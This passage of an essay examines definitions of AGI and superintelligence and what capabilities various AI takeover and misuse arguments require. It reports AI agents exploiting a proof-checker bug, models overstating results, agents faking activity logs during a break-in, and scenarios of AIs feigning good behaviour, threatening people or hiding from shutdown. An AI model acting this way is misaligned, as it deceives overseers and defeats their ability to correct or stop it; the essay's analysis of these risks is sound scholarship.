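The Morris levels are the hardest to apply. In early 2026 Todd judged that AI had not reached Competent, because it was worse than almost all humans at projects lasting more than a couple of days, navigating by sight, dealing with people who try to cheat it, and learning from long experience. He also thought it weaker than experts at original research. Parts of that assessment soon went out of date. Todd wrote that the best models couldn't finish a Pokémon game, but by July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one. On research, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent AI results, including a "blowup" proof for the forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, written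 in a form that a computer can check.

Yet performance is still uneven across tasks. 吴 reports that the September version of Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates office procedures. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* site, which also ranks models on professional spreadsheet work, the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 38.3% and Astra scored 22.9%. If "a wide range" of tasks includes messy office work, a claim to the Competent level remains doubtful.

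These scores don't settle whether a model meets the charter's test either. A score of 41.4% would count against a model only if people did better on the same tasks, and none of these figures comes with a human score. According to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes, OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. TNW reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on another test weighted by economic value. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. Under the charter, doing the same work faster might well count as outperforming him, but one researcher's experience doesn't show how Astra compares with people across most of the economy.

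Judging newer models by the Hendrycks definition requires new scores, because the official site for *A Definition of AGI* gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would surely score higher, at least on reasoning. Whether any could reach 100% depends largely on long-term memory and on whether the testers would allow supporting software like the software that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

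### What depends on the label

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether a system counted as AGI. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI under an agreement that would have denied it the benefits of any AGI. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents that set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. By that standard, a highly capable system that OpenAI gave away would not be AGI, while a narrow but lucrative product might be. The terms later required independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Fletcher and Khan point out that such a clause can reward a company for delaying the announcement or keeping the definition vague, even if the technology stays the same.

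That trigger appears to be gone. In spring 2026 the two companies amended their agreement to make Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive through 2032, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026). In September Brockman said the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using. Brockman may have been sincere, but his announcement carried less weight than it would have when it could have ended Microsoft's rights.

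Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. Lawmakers who used the term would face the same argument over which systems qualify, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by applying to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

### Whether to keep the term

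Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before Astra's release, according to 吴. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". Todd would ideally replace "AGI" with more precise milestones, such as AI that can do all of a company's coding, automate AI research, or do most remote jobs as cheaply as a skilled person. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar list, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They note that some of these abilities could arrive before AGI. A government worried about pandemics would learn more from testing whether an AI can engineer such a pathogen than from any debate about general intelligence.

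But the precise terms haven't caught on. Todd finds that almost all online searches are still for "AI" and "AGI", and people will go on making claims about AGI whether or not specialists approve of the word. "AGI" also refers to something the separate milestones miss, a single system able to do nearly everything a person can do with their mind. Todd worries that announcing AGI too early could make people complacent. If they hear it has arrived but see little change in their lives, they may conclude that it was never a big deal and be unprepared for a system that really could replace most workers.

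The best course is to keep the term AGI and insist that anyone who uses it name a test that specifies which tasks count, which people the system has to match, what software and memory it may use, and whether strength in one area can make up for failure in another. Brockman could have said that Astra, with its memory features on, learns unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people, and that OpenAI had not yet shown that the system outperforms people at most valuable work. Both statements fit the evidence without requiring agreement on what AGI is.

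## Deciding whether a system counts as superintelligent

Defining superintelligence as AI far above human ability doesn't settle which people the AI has to outperform. A system could be far better than any individual and still do worse than a university or a large company, and the main definitions disagree about whether such a system would count as superintelligent.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

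In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. He expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

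Good's definition rules out a machine if any human can keep up with it in even one intellectual activity. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) relaxes this slightly, requiring a system to be much smarter than even the most capable people in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It leaves open whether the system is conscious and what it is made of. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, similarly requires a system to be far better than humans at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest".

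In 1998 Bostrom said that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but they are much worse than one person at many other tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

The 2014 book describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarizes:

- **Speed:** it does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
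- **Collective:** it consists of many smaller minds working together.
- **Quality:** it can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing system across many very general domains, so an ordinary company doesn't qualify. Different forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. In the reading guide's example, someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only a little faster than one. But each form could eventually build the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things.

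### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, turned that definition into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person. An environment μ is a task that a computer could in principle simulate, and it gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The score Υ is therefore the agent's average performance across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more.

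Legg and Hutter's measure favours simple tasks because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should bet on the simpler rule, so their measure gives higher scores to agents that do so on average.

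Suppose there are only three tasks, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that scores 1 on the most complex task and 0 on the others gets a total of about 0.001. A mediocre learner that scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0 gets 0.2, about 200 times as much. For the same reason, the chess computer Deep Blue scores lower on this measure than a very simple program that keeps statistics on which actions have earned rewards. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

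The measure gives every agent a single number, so it treats intelligence as a continuum. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The formula doesn't specify where human-level intelligence ends and superintelligence begins, so people have to choose that point.

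Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K(μ) means finding the length of the shortest program that computes the environment μ, but some candidate programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. There are also infinitely many environments, so a practical test could only use a sample. Legg and Hutter accept this because a definition can be sound even if tests only approximate it. Mathematicians, for example, can define a random sequence precisely but can only check a given sequence for a limited number of patterns.

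The choice of weights is more open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Average performance over all computable worlds may also be a poor guide to performance in the actual one. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for processing what the human senses detect. A measure that ranked people below a program unable to hold a conversation would be little help in judging which systems are useful or dangerous. The formula is more useful for explaining why superintelligence requires breadth than for deciding whether a system is superintelligent.

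### Google DeepMind's standard

Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper from June 2026 that Genewein and colleagues have since revised. The paper uses the idea of a continuum but defines the levels by comparison with people.

| Level | Comparison group | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | The median human | Most cognitive tasks |
| In between | Human experts, whom the system matches but does not beat | A broad set of tasks |
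| Superintelligence | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology | Virtually all domains of human activity |

A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts, roughly as many as work in an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. It must also take perhaps a tenth of the time or less, which means about a year for work that took the experts ten.

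The paper limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. With unlimited technology, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no AI could count as better than humans.

This standard is much higher than Bostrom's. An AI could be much smarter than the best human in every field and still not match the output of 20,000 specialists over a decade. Bostrom would call it a superintelligence, but it would not meet the DeepMind definition. No person is an expert in everything, and a system that reached expert level in everything, but no higher, would fall between AGI and superintelligence. According to the paper, it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

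Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of humans. They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition, partly because it could set the standard even higher. People might still be able to improve an AI's results long after it had surpassed them.

### Testing the standard on the proofs of 2026

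On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" under a smooth outside force, producing infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. Computers have checked both proofs.

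The Navier–Stokes agents easily met the speed requirement. Ten years is about 87,600 hours and a tenth of that is 8,760, but the agents took only 88.

It is harder to say whether they beat the experts, because nobody has assigned tens of thousands of coordinated mathematicians to one problem for a decade. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, which is strong evidence that it is hard, but they mostly worked separately and in much smaller numbers. Humans may have been closer to the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

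The proofs also don't show what AI can do reliably or alone. A few famous successes don't show how often the same systems fail on problems of similar difficulty. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis at first, but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Even a system that beat every mathematician would not be superintelligent unless it did as well in virtually every other domain. For this reason, the DeepMind paper excludes AlphaGo, which outplays all humans at Go. The models behind the proofs can do far more than AlphaGo, but such models still have uneven abilities, as GPT-6 Astra's low score on office procedures suggests. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, so a superhuman result in mathematics doesn't even establish that a system is an AGI.

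Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because software can check every step of a proof and the work needs no laboratory. Thousands of agents can try different approaches without waiting for a person to judge them. In contrast, no program can check in advance whether a peace agreement will last, and a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

Proving an existing conjecture may also require less originality than developing a new theory. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between exploring an existing way of thinking and creating a new one. Genewein and colleagues classify most AI achievements so far, including new theorems, as exploration or as the simpler work of combining familiar ideas. As a test of whether AI can create a new way of thinking, they cite a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in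 the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 Hassabis said that AI clearly could not. A proof can introduce new concepts too, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be more original than this classification suggests.

Success in many unrelated fields would be better evidence of superintelligence, especially in fields where no program can check the answer. For example, AI systems might develop treatments that work in patients much faster than the whole pharmaceutical industry does, run companies that consistently outcompete the best human-run ones, and produce new scientific theories that experiments then confirm. Testing the DeepMind standard directly would be impractical because it would occupy tens of thousands of experts for a decade. The paper suggests substitutes, such as having AI systems compete with one another, as chess engines do, or write tests for one another.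 It also warns that people might not recognize a superintelligence if they gave it only mundane tasks.

### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways of getting from AGI to superintelligence, several of which could happen at once:

- **Scaling:** developers use more computing power, larger models and more data.
- **New paradigms:** researchers find a fundamentally different way to build AI, perhaps one that needs much less data or energy.
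- **Groups:** many AGIs work together and achieve more than any of them could alone.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

Only scaling has a record that forecasters can extrapolate. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplied together, these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". If this continued for ten years, effective compute would grow 10 billion-fold, and for each copy of a model that developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people on Earth.

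Running many copies of an AGI could produce what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, even though no single copy becomes smarter. AI systems can copy their memories exactly and share what they learn far faster than people can. Millions of AGIs, each about as intelligent as an ordinary person but much faster, might therefore outperform any human organization. But human groups benefit from members who know different things and think differently, and nobody knows how much a million copies of the same model would gain from working together.

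Recursive improvement could take several forms. AI can write better code or design better chips for its successors. It can produce data for them to learn from, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. Groups of AI systems could specialize and use the resources this saves to add more specialists.

The paper lists seven possible bottlenecks. Developers could run short of good training data, money, chips or energy. Today's neural networks might not be able to reach AGI. AI research could become harder, and governments could deliberately slow it down.

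One possible bottleneck to superintelligence is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot discover new ones. For example, a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not get to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. Even if this barrier kept each AI near human level, large groups of AIs might still surpass that level.

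The "evaluation problem" is that AI can't keep improving unless there is a way to tell better work from worse, and people may be unable to judge superhuman work. In one experiment the paper describes, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents exposed the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and then staged a boycott. Using that checker to train the next generation of agents would have rewarded cheating.

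### Whether there would be an intelligence explosion

Good's intelligence explosion requires recursive improvement to be fast and to continue for a long time. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that its defenders have not given good enough reasons to expect either. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI could approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

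An intelligence explosion would require extraordinarily fast growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. World population seemed to grow in a similar way for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

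Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- **One bottleneck can delay everything.** If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous but the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster.
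- **Physical limits get in the way.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear improvements in areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

The last point depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a player's rating rises steadily, their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. It isn't obvious whether ratings or odds are the better measure of intelligence.

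The dispute about ideas is more important. Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to maintain that pace grew 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues reply that it would be much easier to add AI researchers than human ones. A company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, then after a little over a year, running 18 times as many copies would cost no more than running the original number did.

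Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the nature of the problems, no matter who is working on them. A physicist who commented on *Superintelligence 5* gave the example of research on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable one could require stacking flawless sheets of different materials with wires in exact positions. Adding researchers would not make the simple experiments available again.

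Both sides could be right about these facts and still disagree about an explosion, because the outcome depends on whether research speeds up faster than improvements get harder. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement doubles the speed of AI research. If each new improvement requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 times as long. The intervals are then 1 year, 0.75 years, 0.56 years and so on, and they total less than 4 years however many improvements there are. If each improvement requires three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. Progress would reach some physical limit either way, but in the first case AI might be far beyond human ability by then.

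The philosopher David Chalmers argued for the faster case. He thought a 10% increase in intelligence would probably produce a next generation more than 10% better. As an example, he suggested that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It doesn't show that the pattern would continue through many generations of AI.

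Thorstad's argument counts more against a sudden intelligence explosion than against superintelligence itself. Groups of AGIs could still reach the DeepMind standard gradually, over decades. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption and that such growth normally levels off. They disagree with Thorstad mainly about the growing difficulty of research, which they think may be only a minor obstacle once AI can do much of the research.

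### How much AI speeds up AI research

Thorstad wrote before AI did much AI research, and there is now some direct evidence. The evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the estimate is hard for outsiders to check.

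*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts.

AI has done worse at inventing methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to develop a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated these results. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

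These findings suggest that AI already speeds up AI research substantially, at least where the goal is clear, but they don't show that an explosion has begun. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, because one estimate of a doubled pace can't show how long the acceleration will last. Repeated measurements would be more informative. An explosion would look much more likely if Anthropic's pace kept doubling at shorter and shorter intervals, whereas a pace that stayed at twice the old rate would mean AI had given research a single large boost.

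### Why superintelligence would not be all-powerful

A superintelligence could not send information faster than light or compute without using energy. It would have to wait for the results of any experiment it could not simulate accurately, including many on living things, economies and societies. It would need time, materials and energy to build machines. It could not measure the world with perfect precision, so some things would remain unpredictable. It would also face logical limits. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

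Limits of this kind reveal little about what a superintelligence could achieve in practice. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can yet predict whether it could cure every disease or unify the theories of modern physics. A problem may be impossible to solve perfectly but easy to solve well enough. For example, chess has too many possible games for even a superintelligence to search them all and play provably perfectly, but today's chess engines already beat every human player.

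## Finding out what kind of AI a risk argument needs

Some warnings about AI concern a superintelligence that nobody could stop, and others concern a chatbot that helps a terrorist. Evidence that superintelligence is impossible would refute the first kind but not the second. So when judging a warning, it helps to know how capable the AI would have to be to cause the harm described.

You can find out what kind of AI a risk argument needs by listing its premises, including unstated ones, and noting the least capable system that would make each one true. The argument needs the most capable system on that list. The table applies this method to the standard argument that AI could take over, as Swoboda and colleagues present it.

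| Premise | Least capable system that would make it true |
|---|---|
| People fail to specify exactly what they want from an AI | Current AI |
| The AI seeks things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and its own survival | An AI that can plan and understands that people could switch it off |
| AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people | An AGI that can do AI research |
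| The AI resists when people try to correct it | An AI that can plan and understands that people could change its goals |
| People cannot regain control | Superintelligence |

The first premise is the problem of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. The second is the "instrumental convergence thesis". An AI can't achieve anything when it's switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

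Only the last premise requires superintelligence, and the premise about self-improvement explains where the superintelligence comes from. Anyone who can give another reason why people would fail to regain control can drop both superintelligence and the self-improvement premise from the argument.

### Arguments that need superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a modern AI rather than writing it line by line, and the training can produce goals that nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly have goals other than human flourishing, and would pursue them by taking the matter and energy people need to live. They argue that people would lose the conflict and have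 no second chance. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticizes the book for adopting Good's and Bostrom's reasoning and presenting the result as a certainty.

This argument does depend on superintelligence. A single AI with equally strange goals and only ordinary human abilities might commit serious crimes, but people could catch it and shut it down.

The best objection is that alignment may improve along with capability. El Louadi says that developers using standard techniques have reduced measured rates of catastrophic failure by orders of magnitude, year after year. He adds that chatbots tend to flatter their users, which looks more like excessive deference than ruthless pursuit of hidden goals. If such progress continued, a superintelligence might have acceptable aims.

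The reply is that all this evidence comes from systems people can still correct, and that an AI that understood its situation could have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. A safety specialist at Google DeepMind made this point in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

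That reply weakens the objection but doesn't prove that a superintelligence would be hostile. Together, the objection and the reply support taking the risk seriously, but not the near-certainty in the book's title. Soares himself says experts are divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilization at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%.

### Arguments that need many human-level systems

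Holden Karnofsky, who has spent much of his career directing philanthropic money, replaces superior intelligence with superior numbers. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations to train it and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy, so the computation used in training could instead pay for

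10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 317 million years.

The company that trained the AI could use as much computation as training took to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more of themselves on each one, until billions of copies were running.

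The result depends on how much computation training takes relative to running each copy. If each copy took ten times as much computation to run and training took the same amount, there would be about 32 million copies, or less than 1% of the working-age population. That would still be a very large workforce with the skills of well-paid scientists and programmers. Karnofsky compares it to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

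Karnofsky argues that the AIs would guard against people switching off their servers by behaving well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, or fake records so that a company's own servers seemed to be doing normal work. Faking records is no longer purely hypothetical, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs, although investigators caught them.

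Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does not require superintelligence either. Carlsmith considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They are also strategically aware, which means they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. His argument has six premises:

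1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and do enormous damage.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
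6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's systems don't correspond exactly to either AGI or superintelligence. A system could be better than any human at hacking and persuasion but very bad at office procedures. It would then fail most tests of AGI but still have the abilities his argument requires. The fifth premise is the most demanding, but many such systems acting at once could satisfy it, even if none could overpower humanity alone.

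This kind of argument is weakest in explaining why AIs would try to take over. Karnofsky sets the question aside by supposing that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines a country of AI "geniuses" that can think ten times as fast as people, and says the key question is whether it would choose to take over. Critics also point out that many companies and governments will have their own AIs, which should create a balance of power. Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if all the AIs sided with one another. But if most stayed loyal to people, they would protect people from the rest.

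A participant in the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adds that every AGI must be safe, not just the first, unless existing AGIs stop the unsafe ones. If developers built 20 AGIs and each had an independent 5% chance of being catastrophically misaligned, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Whether a misaligned AGI could do much harm would depend on whether the others could stop it.

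The Hugging Face break-in makes large-scale cooperation among AIs more believable than it was in 2022. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the agents involved as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. But those agents were trying to do well on a test, which is very different from trying to rule the world. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe even if no superintelligence were involved, though probably not an existential one.

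### Arguments that need neither

Misuse arguments don't require the AI to have any aims of its own. Swoboda and colleagues describe the worry that language models could make expert knowledge about weapons available to people without the training to acquire it themselves. Small groups, or even individuals, might then be able to do what once took a state. Such an argument has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass death.
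2. Lack of knowledge is one of the things stopping them.
3. An AI supplies that knowledge despite its developer's safeguards.
4. Humanity never recovers from the result.

An AI well short of AGI could satisfy the third premise if it knew enough about one subject. The first two are about people, and the fourth is mostly about the weapon and the world's defences. (The slow accumulation of smaller harms doesn't require AGI either.)

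One objection is that attackers need materials, practical skill and enough secrecy to avoid arrest, as well as knowledge, and that AI can help defenders too. The reply is that even a low success rate becomes dangerous when many more people can try. If ten groups could make a serious attempt and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10%. With 200 groups, it would be about 87%.

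This reply is strong if the question is whether AI misuse could cause a global catastrophe. It is weaker as a defence of the fourth premise, because more attempts don't make any one disaster harder to recover from. Karnofsky thinks civilization is fairly robust, since it came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse.

### Whether the classic argument changes the meaning of "intelligence"

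Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk from superintelligence rests on an ambiguity. They reduce it to two premises and a conclusion:

- **Premise 1:** Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
- **Premise 2:** Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Bostrom calls this the "orthogonality thesis".
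- **Conclusion:** Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

In the first premise, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities taken to a higher level. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true when "intelligence" has the meaning used there. But an argument is valid only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout, so they try each meaning in both premises.

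If intelligence is general in both premises, the second becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals and change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see it as a waste of a life, and a superintelligence should be at least as able to reflect in this way.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the first premise becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it only evaluates play on the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI capable of those thoughts could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think supporters of the argument decide arbitrarily which thoughts an AI could have.

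Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could have all of these thoughts without acting on them. Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips, and someone asks it to consider protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to, so it will nearly always keep its present goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changes its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. The first AI then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

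On this account, the line between what a superintelligence would care about and what it wouldn't isn't arbitrary, because it depends on the goals the AI already has. A superintelligence could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but knowing this would not make it care about them. It would care about being switched off, because that would interfere with one of its goals.

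Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal. That assumption could fail if there are objective moral truths, and any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them and must act on them once it does. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. Even if it holds, people might not be safe. For example, if morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might replace humans with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

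Uncertainty about moral truth therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true, and gives the Tall Order a 30% chance of being true. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10%, or 7%.

The argument still works with a weaker second premise, that an AI with general intelligence could have goals that conflict with human survival. This premise uses "intelligence" in the same sense as the first. Müller and Cannon show that general intelligence makes moral reflection possible, and they point out that humans sometimes revise their goals and act accordingly. But a risk exists unless a superintelligence would reliably do the same, and many intelligent people have understood the moral case against what they were doing and done it anyway.

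*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses supporters of the orthogonality thesis of treating the claim that an AI could have almost any goal as if it showed that a hostile AI is likely. The thesis supports only the first claim. How likely dangerous goals are depends on how developers train their systems and how well they can check the results, so no argument about the meaning of intelligence can settle it.

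Müller and Cannon's objection also does little to weaken the other kinds of argument. They accept that a highly capable AI without general intelligence could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

### "AGI is here, so extinction is near"

Greg Brockman's announcement and Jacob Coxon's warning made this conclusion easy to draw in September 2026. The argument is missing the premise that AGI will soon have both aims that threaten human survival and the power to achieve them.

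A risk argument can fill the gap in two main ways. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares has to add that AGI will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that nobody will have learned to align it by then. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky has to add that developers will run AGI in enormous numbers, that most of the copies will turn against people together, and that they will find somewhere safe from shutdown.

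The step from AGI to superintelligence has some support. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic is consistent with this. In June, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology had accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improvement, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The companies' commercial motives are a good reason to want outside measurements, which METR has since begun to supply. But faster research doesn't show that the resulting AI would be hostile, and that half of the missing premise still needs evidence.

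### "Superintelligence is far off, so there is no existential risk"

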